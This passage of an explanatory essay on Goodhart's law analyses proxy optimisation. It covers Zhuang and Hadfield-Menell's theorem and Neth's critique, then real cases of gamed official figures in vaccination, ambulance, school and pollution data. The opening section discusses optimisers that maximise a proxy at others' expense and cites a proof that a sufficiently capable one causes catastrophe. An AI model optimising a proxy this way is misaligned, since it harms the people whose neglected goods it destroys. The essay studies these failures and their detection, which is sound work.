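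Starting from (2, 2), total value instead rises from 4 to 6, when x reaches 4 and the resources run out. Pushing x further lowers total value to the same 4.25, still slightly above where it started.

Neth's first objection to a stronger theorem in the same paper uses this second starting point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that total value eventually falls below any given level, provided that a compactness condition holds and some neglected good has a low enough lower bound. Compactness means, loosely, that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or undesirable. Neth's example satisfies compactness, yet pushing x from (2, 2) does no net harm, because y cannot fall below 0. The theorem covers cases where lower bounds are very low, and in a real case they might not be.

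His other objection is that compactness excludes reasonable views about value, because it fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. For example, total value can be rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 without changing the ranking of states. Maximising x still leads to the same bad corner, but compactness no longer holds.

Neth proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance requires that every best state keeps at least one neglected good above its lower bound. Maximising the proxy then does not reach a best state, although it may still improve on the present. Actual Balance requires that some neglected good is above its lower bound today, and that every feasible state with that good at its lower bound is worse than today. Maximising the proxy then makes things worse than today. In the example, Minimal Balance holds from both starting points, but Actual Balance holds only from (3, 3).

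He measures the damage from maximising x against both the best state and the status quo. It loses about 2.4 relative to the best state, so the proxy is the better choice if finding and pursuing the true goal would lose more than that. Relative to the status quo, it loses 1.75 when starting from (3, 3) and gains 0.25 when starting from (2, 2).

Neth's conditions are more useful than compactness because people can check them against a real case. But Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion. If a good is certain to reach its lower bound, and every state where it does is worse than today, then it follows immediately that the push will do harm. The substantive questions are whether a campaign would drive the good that low and whether gains elsewhere could make up for it.

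Both papers also assume that having more of any good always uses up resources. This rules out cases where one good reduces the resources needed for another, as when healthier children learn faster. Suppose y reduces the resources needed for x, so that the limit becomes 2^x/(1 + y) + 2^y ≤ 20. Somebody who cares only about x would now keep y at about 2.5, because cutting y further would increase the resources needed for x. Total value would be about 8.2. A policy that maximizes one good can therefore preserve another that it doesn't value, if the first depends on the second, but only at the level that maximizes the first.

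To keep the gains and avoid the fall, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest changing the proxy as conditions change, so that it always covers the goods that yield the most value per unit of resources. At (4, 2) in Neth's example, an extra bit of y takes a quarter of the resources that the same amount of x does, so the target should switch to y. This works only if the optimiser wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for people to respond. Neth objects that it also requires measuring every good, when the proxy was used because the goods were hard to measure. He suggests stopping whenever things seem to be getting worse, which requires less knowledge but can fail if the harm appears late. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) offers a reason for restraint, proving in a different model that an imperfect proxy can improve on the present if the optimiser's capabilities are limited enough,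 but that a sufficiently capable optimiser causes a catastrophe.

### When people respond to rewards

A ministry rarely raises test scores itself. It pays or threatens people who do, and they choose how. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model a worker who divides effort among several tasks, some easier to measure than others. Pay is a fixed wage plus a bonus for each measured result:

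pay = wage + α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + …

Each x is a measured result that depends partly on effort and partly on chance, and each α is a bonus rate. The worker weighs expected pay against the burden of effort and the risk of an uncertain income. If that burden depends only on total effort, a bonus on one task draws effort away from the others.

Suppose a teacher works 40 hours a week for a fixed wage, with 20 on tested skills and 20 on curiosity and clear writing. Pupils gain 2√(t₁t₂), where t₁ and t₂ are the hours on each, so neither is much use without the other. The gain is 40. A bonus for test scores then leads the teacher to work 50 hours, with 45 on tested skills and 5 on the rest. The gain drops to 30, even though the teacher works harder and scores have probably risen. The teacher keeps those last 5 hours only out of habit, and without them the gain would be zero.

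Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that a fixed wage can be best even when a good measure of one task exists and workers respond strongly to bonuses. The harder it is to measure the competing tasks, the weaker the bonus on the measured one should be. An employer can also divide the work, giving the easily measured tasks to one person with a strong bonus and the rest to another with a weak one. In a school, that could mean different teachers for basic skills and higher-level thinking, if the two can be taught separately.

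Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, considers pay based on something other than what the employer wants, and shows that it generally gives imperfect incentives even if the worker does not mind risk. What counts in his model is the relation at the margin, between the effect of an action on the measure and the effect of the same action on the goal. A simple version has several actions, each of which raises the score by f and learning by g per unit. If people do more of each action in proportion to what it earns them, a bonus rate of α changes learning by:

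change in learning = α × (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂ + f₃g₃ + …)

The table gives invented figures for a bonus rate of 1.

| Action | Effect on score per unit (f) | Effect on learning per unit (g) | Units chosen | Gain in score | Change in learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining better | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Drilling old test papers | 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 9 | 1.5 |
| Pushing weak pupils out | 2 | −2 | 2 | 4 | −4 |
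| Total | | | | 14 | −0.5 |

Before the bonus, schools may have differed mainly in how well they explained things, which would make scores and learning almost perfectly correlated. That correlation does not help predict the effect of the bonus, because the bonus rewards drilling and exclusion more than explanation. A larger bonus increases the loss. But if the ministry enforces a ban on pushing pupils out, the same bonus raises the score by 10 and learning by 3.5. The same target can therefore work or fail depending on which actions are open to people.

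### When the causes run in different directions

Two indicators can have a correlation of 0.8 because one causes the other or because a third thing causes both. The table describes three structures that give exactly this correlation, with every variable in standard deviations. T is the target, Y is the outcome people care about, X is a common cause, and e, e₁ and e₂ are independent chance influences.

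| Structure | Equations | Effect on Y of raising T directly by 1 | What would raise Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target causes outcome | Y = 0.8T + 0.6e | 0.8 | Raising T |
| Common cause | T = 0.89X + 0.45e₁; Y = 0.89X + 0.45e₂ | 0 | Raising X |
| Outcome causes target | T = 0.8Y + 0.6e | 0 | Acting on Y itself |

Vaccination is a target that causes the outcome, child survival, so a campaign that vaccinates more children should save lives. Books at home and marks at school may be correlated largely because educated parents affect both. To the extent that this explains the correlation, delivering books to every home would do little for marks, whereas educating future parents would raise both.

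Crime statistics illustrate the remaining structure. Less crime leads to fewer complaints, which lower the official figure. Police can lower the figure by reducing crime, but they can also lower it by discouraging complaints, which makes nobody safer. Manheim and Garrabrant call the second approach intervening on an intermediary. They distinguish it from changing the measure directly, as a teacher does by altering marks, though neither affects the goal.

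The correlation after the policy is a poor guide to which structure applies, as it was for the five districts' test scores. If every home gets the same number of extra books, the correlation stays at 0.8 even though marks do not improve. If all parents reach the same high level of education, books and marks both rise, but their correlation falls to zero because only chance differences remain.

### Recognising the mechanism in policy data

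The table matches Manheim and Garrabrant's four types of failure to the models above and suggests what each would look like in a government's records.

| Type | What goes wrong | Closest model | Sign in policy data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Picking high scorers also picks lucky errors | Selection with normal errors | Top scorers drop back when tested again; the audit measure is high, but less so than the target |
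| Extremal | The target reaches values where the old relation no longer holds | Power-law errors; scarce resources | The relation holds at moderate values and flattens or reverses where the push went furthest |
| Causal | The policy moves the target by a route that bypasses the goal | Common cause; outcome causes target | The target moves when the policy starts, but the outcome stays on its earlier path, even where nobody gained by cheating |
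| Adversarial | People with aims of their own respond to the target | Bonuses on some tasks | Gains cluster in rewarded subjects or just above reward thresholds; the gap from the audit measure widens as stakes rise |

Failures caused by scarce resources fit this scheme least well. They count as extremal because the relation breaks down at extreme values, but it breaks down because somebody took money, staff or time from other goods. This should show up in budgets and timetables before it shows up in outcomes. Other extremal failures involve no such transfer, as in Manheim and Garrabrant's example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for.

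The adversarial type overlaps with all the others, since people may respond to a reward by exploiting luck, going to extremes or changing the figure directly. The standard example is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed cobras. Breeding added a cause of dead snakes unrelated to how many were loose, so the failure was causal as well as adversarial.

Regressional and adversarial failures can look alike in a single year, because the target exceeds the audit measure in both. Records from before the rewards began help separate them. In those years, luck would already have produced a gap among the top scorers, and the selection formula predicts its size from the correlation. If a gap appears only after the rewards begin, or grows with them, luck alone does not explain it.

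## Figures that improve without the thing they report

An ambulance that takes eight minutes and twenty seconds to arrive has missed an eight-minute target. The ambulance service may need another vehicle or different shifts to arrive faster next time, but somebody in the control room can meet the target this time just by typing a different number. In Baker's model, this would be an action that raises the score, does nothing for the goal and takes almost no effort. Anyone who both produces a figure and is held accountable for it can do this, and clinics, schools and local governments are usually in that position.

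Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, studied the English health service in the early 2000s, when the government published rankings of hospitals and ambulance services and managers of the worst ones risked their jobs. They point out that a ministry that sees only the reported figures cannot tell whether a hospital has improved, neglected unmeasured work or altered its data. They expect much of the cheating to come from people who broadly share the ministry's aims but will game a target when they have a reason and an opportunity. Honest staff may start doing the same after seeing that honesty puts them at a disadvantage. The ministry also had an interest in good figures, and nobody in England systematically audited the data.

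Researchers who suspect a figure therefore need evidence that the people reporting it did not control, or did not think to control.

### Comparing official figures with surveys

In 2000 Gavi, an international alliance that funds vaccines in poor countries, began offering governments $20 for each additional child they reported as having received a third dose of the diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis vaccine (DTP3). Clinics supplied the counts through district and regional health offices. *Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation* (Lim, Stein and colleagues, 2008) compared such counts with household surveys, in which interviewers check a child's vaccination card or ask the mother. The study covered 193 countries from 1986 to 2006 and tested whether the gap between the two grew when Gavi's payments began, allowing for fixed differences between countries and for changes common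 to all of them.

The 51 countries that received payments from Gavi reported 13.9 million additional vaccinated children, while the estimate from surveys was 7.4 million, with an uncertainty range of 5.7 to 9.2 million. Gavi had paid out $290 million, or about $39 for each additional child in the survey estimate.

According to the University of Washington's *Global childhood immunization coverage growing at only half the officially reported rate* (2008), six of the 51 countries overstated their gains about fourfold, while eight understated them. Niger and Mali reported almost complete coverage when surveys put it nearer 50 per cent. But official figures were already too high before Gavi made any payments. In 1999 global coverage was 81 per cent in official figures and 69 per cent in surveys. By 2006 the figures were 90 and 74, so the gap had widened from 12 points to 16.

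To isolate the effect of Gavi's bonus for DTP3 vaccination, Sandefur and Glassman (2015), in *The Political Economy of Bad Data*, compared DTP3 with measles vaccination, which the bonus did not reward. They used 91 surveys from 41 African countries. Official DTP3 coverage was 13 per cent higher after 2000 than before, and it had grown 4.6 per cent more than coverage in the surveys. About half of that excess also appeared for measles, which left 2.3 per cent specific to DTP3. When they compared changes over time instead of levels, the extra discrepancy for DTP3 was 4.5 per cent a year.

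Dolan and MacNeil (2017), in *Comparison of inflation of third dose diphtheria tetanus pertussis (DTP3) administrative coverage*, found no such difference. They matched 71 surveys with official figures for children who reached vaccination age between 2009 and 2013. The median gap was 27 points for DTP3 and between 26 and 30 for the other vaccines, and DTP3 did not stand out among countries eligible for Gavi's support either. The gaps are partly an artefact, because the comparison counted only vaccinations that interviewers could confirm from a card, and families lose cards. But lost cards should affect all the vaccines, so they don't explain why DTP3 looked like the rest.

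The two results are compatible if the payments added a modest distortion to a large one with other causes, and if the modest part later faded or spread to other vaccines. Those other causes may include clinics counting doses they sent out instead of doses they gave, and officials dividing by an outdated estimate of the number of children. According to the Center for Global Development's *Routine Vaccination Data Is Becoming Systematically Biased Toward Optimism*, the World Health Organization and UNICEF lowered the average estimate they received from a low-income country by less than one percentage point in 1999 and by six points in 2017. Gavi had abandoned the $20 scheme by then, and the think tank's researchers say they do not know why the bias grew. The corrections may have grown only because the agencies became stricter.

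Sandefur and Glassman found a similar problem in schools, but here the national government was the one being misled. Many African governments replaced primary school fees with a grant for each pupil, so schools that reported more pupils received more money. The table shows the change in the share of children in primary school, in percentage points, for four of the 21 periods they examined.

| Country and period | Fees ended | Change in official figure | Change in survey | Difference |
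|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya, 1998–2003 | 2003 | +17.8 | −3.6 | 21.4 |
| Rwanda, 2005–2010 | 2003 | +16.9 | +1.9 | 15.0 |
| Ethiopia, 2000–2005 | 2002 | +21.6 | +12.0 | 9.6 |
| Tanzania, 1999–2004 | 2001 | +36.9 | +38.1 | −1.2 |

Across all the periods, the end of school fees was associated with an additional gap of about 10 points between official and survey growth. Some of this gap may not come from dishonest reporting. The Center for Global Development's *Delivering on the Data Revolution in Sub-Saharan Africa* notes that registers include children who enrol but don't attend, whereas surveys measure attendance. A pupil who moves from an unregistered private school to a free public one also raises the official figure without raising the number of children in school.

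Tanzania's schools had the same reason to exaggerate, and the country's official level of schooling in 2004 was 13 points above the survey's. But the survey also recorded a very large rise in schooling, slightly larger than the official one, so the schools' motive to exaggerate is not evidence that there was no gain.

### Bunching at a threshold

Surveys are expensive, and many targets have no independent measure to check them against. When a target has a sharp cut-off, though, the official data alone are sometimes enough to detect cheating.

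A target dating from 1996 required English ambulance services to reach 75 per cent of calls classed as immediately life-threatening (category A) within eight minutes, but only three services met it in the year to March 2001. The government began including ambulance services in its public "star ratings" in 2002, and 26 of 31 services reported meeting the target by 2005.

The number of ambulance calls should fall gradually as response time increases, but in some services it rose to a spike at eight minutes and then dropped abruptly. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) describes how the health inspectorate tested this pattern. The inspectorate fitted a line to the number of calls at each response time between 7:01 and 8:00, used it to predict the number between 8:01 and 9:00, and compared the prediction with the record. In most of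 the suspicious cases, the actual number lay outside the range that chance would produce 95 per cent of the time. Staff in about a third of services had "corrected" the recorded times of late arrivals to eight minutes or less.

The inspectorate estimated that corrections raised a service's reported performance by at most 6 per cent. Since reported performance had improved by up to 20 per cent, Bevan and Hamblin conclude that much of the gain was real. Wales and Scotland had the same eight-minute target but did not rank their services publicly, and their share meeting the target remained below 60 per cent.

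That conclusion is probably right, but the 6 per cent covers only retyped times. Services also decided which calls belonged in category A, and the share of calls they put there ranged from under 10 per cent to over 50 per cent. Staff at many services alleged that colleagues downgraded a call if the ambulance was going to be late. At first, inspectors found hard evidence of this only once. In 2006, after whistle-blowers came forward, an audit found that six of the 31 services had recorded response times inaccurately, and that some had reclassified calls afterwards to suit the time achieved. Wiltshire's control room altered the times of nearly 600 category A calls in 2005 and 2006, about three years after inspectors had identified the service as one of the worst offenders.

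Hospital emergency departments show the same mixture. Officially, 96 per cent of patients in 2004–05 spent less than four hours there, but only 77 per cent of surveyed patients said they had. The survey figure had been 69 per cent two years earlier, so patients had noticed an improvement, though a less impressive one than the hospitals reported.

From 2004, China's government gave each province ceilings for several kinds of accidental death, and officials who exceeded them damaged their chances of promotion. Econlife's *A safety incentive that creates unintended consequences* (2015) reports that the programme aimed to cut deaths by 2.5 per cent a year, and that 20 provinces adopted a rule called "no safety, no promotion". Fisman and Wang's *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (2017) reports a sharp break in the totals at the ceiling in every category. If officials could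 lower the totals only by making work and roads safer, totals just above a ceiling would be about as common as totals just below it.

Manipulation is a more likely explanation for the sharp break than real safety measures, such as a province closing dangerous mines in December when it is close to its limit, because nobody can control fatal accidents that precisely. Fisman and Wang also found larger falls in reported deaths where municipal officials had safety incentives of their own. The incentives may have worked better when they reached the people in charge of local safety, or they may have given more people a reason to hide deaths. The bunching alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

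False reports can also affect whom governments choose for office. In *The Limits of Meritocracy*, Suárez Serrato, Wang and Zhang studied how Chinese mayors enforced the One Child Policy. Mayors' self-reported results predicted who won promotion, but a measure they could not manipulate did not. False grain reports earlier in Chinese history had far worse consequences.

### Patterns that honest records rarely produce

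To detect teachers who altered answer sheets, Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, searched test data from Chicago's public schools for classes with both unexpected score changes and suspicious patterns in the pupils' answers. They had to combine these signs because this kind of cheating leaves no spike at a threshold and nobody surveys the pupils afterwards.

Six weak pupils in a class might get most questions on a test wrong but all choose the correct answers to the same five hard questions in a row. With four options per question, the chance that one of them would guess all five is about one in a thousand, and the chance that all six would is negligible. Good teaching of one topic could produce the same pattern, so the class's scores from year to year matter too. If the teacher filled in the answers, the class is likely to do surprisingly well that year and fall back the next,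 when the pupils' answers are their own.

Jacob and Levitt estimated that a teacher or administrator cheated seriously in at least 4 to 5 per cent of elementary classrooms each year. The estimate is a minimum because a careful cheat could avoid detection by varying the answers. They also found that fairly small changes in incentives strongly affected how often cheating occurred. On this estimate, most teachers did not cheat in a given year, so altered answer sheets cannot explain a large rise in scores across a whole city. Score inflation has other sources, which involve real work by teachers and pupils.

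Cuba's infant mortality rate is a harder case because researchers still disagree about whether the figure is false. The rate is the number of deaths before the first birthday per 1,000 live births. The official rate fell from 38.7 in 1970 to 7.9 in 1996 and 4.0 in 2017 and 2018, according to OnCuba News' *Why has infant mortality increased in Cuba*. The rate is one of the health ministry's most important indicators. Berdine, Geloso and Powell, in *Cuban infant mortality and longevity*, say that doctors receive targets for health outcomes and face penalties for missing them.

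A doctor can lower the infant mortality rate by recording a baby who died soon after birth as a late fetal death, since the rate excludes fetal deaths. Deaths just before and just after birth share many causes, so their numbers usually stay roughly in proportion. Berdine and colleagues cite a study in which the ratio of late fetal deaths to deaths in the first week ranged from 1.04 to 3.03 across countries with data. Gonzalez and Gilleskie (2017) put Cuba's ratio at close to six.

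In an invented example, a country reports 12 late fetal deaths and 2 first-week deaths per 1,000 births, a ratio of 6. Reclassifying 1.5 of the fetal deaths as first-week deaths lowers the ratio to 3, and reclassifying about 4.9 lowers it to 1.04. Infant mortality rises by the number reclassified. The economics website Econlib quotes a similar correction for Cuba, which raises the official infant mortality rate from 5.79 to between 7.45 and 11.16 but lowers male life expectancy by only 0.22 to 0.55 years.

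The correction assumes that Cuba's true ratio is like other countries'. Cuba's defenders can reply that a health service unusually good at keeping newborns alive will have few first-week deaths and therefore a high ratio. They can also point to deaths later in infancy, which can't be passed off as stillbirths. In 2015 the official risk of death between the second month and the first birthday was about the same in Cuba as in Chile, a much richer country. But Cuba's reported advantage over Chile was largest in the first week, when deaths can be reclassified as stillbirths, and its ratio of six is about twice the highest among the comparison countries. Some undercounting seems likely, though it would not erase the long decline, because even the highest corrected estimate is less than a third of the 1970 rate.

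Critics separately charge that doctors press women to end risky pregnancies. Cuban couples do end more pregnancies after prenatal diagnosis than Western European couples did in the 1980s and 1990s, at about 7 per 1,000 against 3.5. Fewer babies then die after birth, so the lower death rate is accurate whether or not the parents choose freely. But if doctors coerce them, the women lose their freedom to decide.

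### Taking the record away from the people it judges

If figures fail because the people who produce them have a stake in the results, changing who produces them should help. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They studied the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants were required to have environmental audits but chose and paid their own auditors. They found that auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher.

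In a two-year field experiment, some plants were moved to a new audit system that gave auditors a reason to be accurate. The regulator assigned the auditors at random and paid them from a common fund, and other inspectors repeated some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully and wrongly passed far fewer plants, and the plants then reduced their emissions. Under the old system, buying a good reading cost a plant less than cleaning up, and the reform removed that option. Because the plants in the new system were chosen at random, the experiment is much stronger evidence of causation than any of the comparisons between countries.

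Local officials in China used to be responsible for the air pollution readings by which the central government judged them. During its "war on pollution", the government began to automate monitoring, city by city. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared readings shortly before and after the switch in 654 separate analyses. Reported concentrations of PM10, airborne particles small enough to breathe in, rose immediately by 35 per cent and stayed higher. Cities switched on different days, so a national change in weather or industry cannot explain the jump. Underreporting had been worst in poorer and more polluted cities.

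After the switch, people searched online more often for face masks and air filters. The false readings had themselves done harm, because people had protected themselves less than they would have if they had known how dirty the air was.

Both reforms dealt with something an instrument can measure again, as when an auditor takes a second sample from a chimney. Nobody can go back and time an ambulance trip from last month. Gavi responded by asking for better proof while continuing to pay for results. According to the Center for Global Development, its later guidelines required countries to pass checks against World Health Organization and UNICEF estimates and independent assessments of their data before they received performance payments.

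### What a false figure does to a correlation

Like the burglaries that police falsely recorded as solved, these cases cannot show that one human good has become less correlated with another, but they can easily make it look that way. Surveys found only 7.4 million of the 13.9 million additional vaccinated children in the Gavi countries' official reports. If each child who was actually vaccinated brought the same reduction in deaths as before, an analyst who relied on the official reports would find only about 53 per cent of the expected reduction per child. Vaccination would wrongly appear to have lost nearly half its effect on survival.

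Misreporting can also create a false correlation. If a government exaggerates both vaccination and school enrolment, its figures will show health and education improving together even if neither has changed. Sandefur and Glassman found exaggeration of both in African data, so some of the agreement between official development indicators may come from shared incentives to look successful.

There was good reason to expect the real part of the gain in ambulance response times to help patients. Bevan and Hamblin cite a Scottish study of cardiac arrests in which 6 per cent of patients whom crews reached within 14 minutes survived to leave hospital. The researchers estimated that reaching patients within eight or five minutes would have raised survival to between 8 and 10 per cent. English ambulances probably became much faster, but the star ratings did not record whether patients' hearts started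 beating again or how many patients left hospital alive.

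## Effort moved towards what is counted

A school can raise its test results without falsifying answers if its teachers spend more of the week on what the test covers. Whether the pupils benefit depends on what the teachers cut to make room, and on whether the practice helps with anything besides the next test. Texas in the 1990s is an unusually good case to study because researchers could compare results on the rewarded test with results on an unrewarded one, and later follow the pupils into college and work.

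### The Texas test and its audit

Texas introduced the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS) in 1990 and had it fully running by 1994. Pupils took reading and maths tests in grades 3 to 8 and in grade 10, and had to pass the tenth-grade tests to graduate. Most questions were multiple choice. Klein and colleagues report that teachers gave the test to their own pupils and that the state published the questions afterwards. The next year's questions were new but looked very similar.

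The state also used the results to rate schools. Deming, Cohodes and colleagues explain in *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* that a high school's rating depended on its weakest result, which was nearly always the maths pass rate of one group, such as its poor or Hispanic pupils. In 1995, a school needed a pass rate of at least 25 per cent in every group to avoid the bottom rating, "Low-Performing". This minimum rose by five points a year, to 50 per cent in 2000. Newspapers printed the ratings in full-page spreads. A Low-Performing school faced an evaluation that could lead to dismissals or closure. The state rarely went that far, but principals believed their jobs depended on the rating.

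Pass rates rose so quickly that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". About 58 per cent of pupils who started high school in 1994 had passed the eighth-grade maths test, compared with 91 per cent of those who started in 2000.

The audit measure was the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test given to samples of pupils in most states. A national panel decides what it should cover, and trained outsiders usually administer it. Each pupil answers only some of the questions, so the test can cover far more of a subject than one child could get through. Pupils may try less hard on a test that carries no rewards, but Klein and colleagues point out that this should be about equally true every year, so it should not hide an improvement.

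### How much of the gain carried over

Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on the Texas state test rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations, depending on the racial group. On NAEP, a national test used here as a check, they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for the other groups. Only about a third of the gain appeared on NAEP, and the rest is what researchers call score inflation. The Texas system may not have caused even that third, since reading scores rose by a similar amount across the country.

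The exception was fourth-grade maths, where Texan scores on NAEP rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations between 1992 and 1996. This was much more than the national gain, though scores on the state test rose even more. In eighth-grade maths, the gain in Texas was only slightly larger than the national one.

The results of the two tests differed most on the gap between black and white pupils. On the state test, the gap shrank fast, and by 1998 it was about half as large as on NAEP, where it had grown slightly. Klein and colleagues suspect that schools with many poor and minority pupils, which were under the most pressure, did the most coaching. They also found signs of a ceiling. Some pupils were already answering almost everything correctly, so their scores could barely rise while others caught up.

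Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* objects that scores should rise faster on a test built around the state's curriculum than on a general one. This probably explains part of the difference, since Texas wanted its schools to teach the curriculum. But it less easily explains why the racial gap shrank on the state test while it grew on the general one. Some of the rise in state scores may also have had nothing to do with teaching, because Deming and colleagues cite an analysis which found that the content of the state test became easier between 1995 and 1998.

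Klein and colleagues had first become suspicious because of results from another project. In spring 1997, a few weeks after the state test, they gave about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texan schools three tests: a multiple-choice science test, a maths test with written answers, and a science test in which pupils carried out experiments. The table gives the range of correlations they found.

| Measures compared | Among pupils | Among school averages |
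|---|---|---|
| The three unrewarded tests with one another | 0.53 to 0.57 | 0.71 to 0.88 |
| State tests with the unrewarded tests | 0.42 to 0.53 | −0.07 to 0.21 |
| State maths with state reading | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Share of pupils on subsidised lunches with the unrewarded tests | – | −0.66 to −0.76 |
| Share of pupils on subsidised lunches with the state tests | – | −0.21 to 0.13 |

School averages on different tests normally correlate more strongly than individual scores do, because luck on the day evens out across a school. The unrewarded tests followed this pattern, but school averages on the state test had no correlation with averages on the other tests. Unequal coaching could produce this result, as it did for the five invented districts, because it changes how schools rank against each other but not how classmates do. Nobody measured coaching in these schools, so this explanation is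 a guess.

The researchers were reluctant to conclude anything from the 20 schools, which were all in one part of the state and had not been chosen to be representative. The correlation between the two maths tests was 0.02 across schools, and with so few schools its 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.43 to 0.46. Education Next also reports that across all Texan schools, state scores were strongly related to poverty, as usual. The 20 schools were probably unusual, and there are no figures from before the rewards to compare them with, so the statewide comparison with NAEP is much better evidence.

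### A more favourable study from the same institute

Klein's team worked at RAND, a research institute in California, and published its results two weeks before the 2000 presidential election, in which the governor of Texas was running. Three months earlier, another RAND team had praised the state. *Improving Student Achievement* (Grissmer, Flanagan and colleagues, 2000) compared NAEP scores across states and concluded that reform had probably caused maths gains that extra resources could not explain. *RAND Report Tracks State NAEP Gains* (Viadero, 2000) reported that Texan maths scores had risen by about two percentile points a year between 1990 and 1996, twice the national rate. Texas also ranked first once Grissmer's team allowed for family background, with pupils scoring 11 percentile points above similar pupils in California.

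The studies conflict less than the headlines suggested. Grissmer's team used seven NAEP tests up to 1996 and adjusted for family background, whereas Klein's used a different set, included the 1998 results and made no such adjustment. Much of the period Grissmer's team covered also came before the ratings had taken full effect. Grissmer credited smaller classes, more preschool places and better teaching resources, and most of these changes came before 1995. Texan schools may well have been improving for those reasons while state test scores overstated the improvement. A study for the Goals Panel, a federal body that tracked progress in education, had reported that state results mirrored the NAEP gains, and the two did agree in direction.

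### What happened to the pupils

Neither study could show whether pupils were better off as adults. Deming and colleagues used state records of college attendance and earnings to follow 887,713 pupils who started high school between 1995 and 1999. Because the required pass rate rose each year, a school could be safe one year and at risk of failing the next even if its intake had not changed. A school whose weakest group had a predicted pass rate of 35 per cent, give or take 2.5 points, would have been safe in 1995. It would have had an even chance of failing in 1997, when the required rate reached 35 per cent, and would very likely have failed in 1998. The researchers compared pupils at the same school in safe and at-risk years, allowing for their backgrounds and eighth-grade scores.

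Pupils in schools at risk of the bottom rating scored about 0.05 standard deviations higher in tenth-grade maths. They were also 0.6 percentage points more likely to attend a four-year college and 0.4 points more likely to get a degree. The gains were concentrated among pupils who had failed a test in eighth grade. But similar pupils did worse when their school was close to earning a higher rating, called "Recognized". The table shows how each kind of pressure affected these pupils.

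| Outcome for pupils who had failed an eighth-grade test | School at risk of the bottom rating | School close to a higher rating |
|---|---|---|
| Passed tenth-grade maths on time | +4.7 points | No clear change |
| Attended a four-year college | +1.9 points | −1.8 points |
| Earned a bachelor's degree | +1.3 points | −0.7 points |
| Annual earnings at 25 | +$298 | −$748 |
| Newly placed in special education | −0.3 points | +2.4 points |

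Pupils who had failed an eighth-grade test earned about $14,000 on average at 25, so the loss was around 5 per cent of their income and the gain around 2 per cent. In another analysis, which let each year's intake affect the prediction, the gains were spread more evenly across pupils. The losses remained, and the fall in college attendance grew to 2.8 percentage points.

Deming and colleagues think schools responded in the easiest way available to them. A typical school at risk of the bottom rating had 212 pupils in a year group, and only 56 per cent had passed eighth-grade maths, so it could avoid that rating only by teaching many of them better. Those pupils went on to take more maths, including courses well beyond what the exam required, and this extra coursework statistically accounts for nearly all the gain in degrees and earnings.

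A typical school close to the higher rating had 114 pupils in a year group, 84 per cent of whom had passed, so moving a handful of pupils could be enough to earn it. Special-education pupils' scores did not count towards the rating, and these schools more than doubled the rate at which they moved low scorers into special education. Pupils in special education could also graduate without passing the exit exam, and low scorers in these schools completed fewer maths courses. The losses disappear when the researchers control for special-education status. This is strong circumstantial evidence that the placements led to the losses, but not proof, because schools may have picked pupils who were already likely to do worse.

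### Why inflated scores and real benefits can coexist

The same state produced both inflated scores and better-educated adults, which can happen when only part of a score gain reflects learning. Suppose a school raises its results by 0.4 standard deviations, with 0.1 coming from extra maths that pupils remember and 0.3 from familiarity with the format. The audit measure rises by only 0.1, so three-quarters of the reported gain is inflation. The pupils still know more maths than they would have, and may earn more because of it, so the size of the inflation does not show whether the pressure did any good.

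Klein and colleagues looked at Texas as a whole, while Deming and colleagues compared schools within the state that were under more and less pressure. If every school in Texas dropped art to make time for test practice, the second comparison would not show the loss, because both groups of schools would have dropped it.

Mansfield and Slichter (2026), in *The Long-Run Effects of Consequential School Accountability*, compare states and estimate that a typical American system, with high-stakes tests in seven grades, added 0.1 years to the schooling pupils eventually completed. The estimated effects on income and the skill level of people's jobs were also positive, but most were too small to distinguish from zero. They found no evidence in the skills people used at work that schools had taught only for the test. Serious overall harm is therefore unlikely, but an average can hide losses concentrated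 in one group, like those of the low scorers in Texas.

### When the rules changed

In 1999 Texas tried to close the special-education loophole by counting those pupils' scores. This gave schools a new reason to excuse them from the test, which was still allowed, and Choi's *Included To Be Excluded* finds that schools did so much more often, starting with the weakest pupils. For every additional 10 percentage points of a school's pupils who were in special education, the share of special-education pupils taking the test fell by 7 to 10 points, their high-school graduation rate by 0.7 points and their employment rate in their late twenties by 1.2 points.

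Targets based on what happens after school are closer to what people want from schools than test scores are, but they can still draw effort towards whichever part is easiest to deliver. Since 2019, Texas has paid districts bonuses for graduates who enter college with adequate test results or earn a recognised trade certificate, among other routes. In *Resources or Rewards?*, Kyung and Uchida (2025) found that districts with incentives one standard deviation stronger raised the share of final-year pupils with certificates by 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 11 per cent. College enrolment did not clearly change. Because the bonuses were based only on graduates, districts also had a reason to hold back pupils who were unlikely to qualify, and by the third year the graduation rate had fallen by 0.7 points. Earnings a year later nevertheless rose.

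### Teacher pay in Kenya and India

Randomised trials give clearer evidence on how teachers respond to rewards. Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) studied a Kenyan programme in which a Dutch charity offered prizes to teachers in 50 of 100 primary schools, chosen at random. Teachers at the schools with the best average results or the greatest improvement on district exams won prizes, such as suits and tea sets, worth 21 to 43 per cent of a month's salary. The charity gave a very low mark to any pupil who missed the exam, to discourage teachers from pushing out weak pupils.

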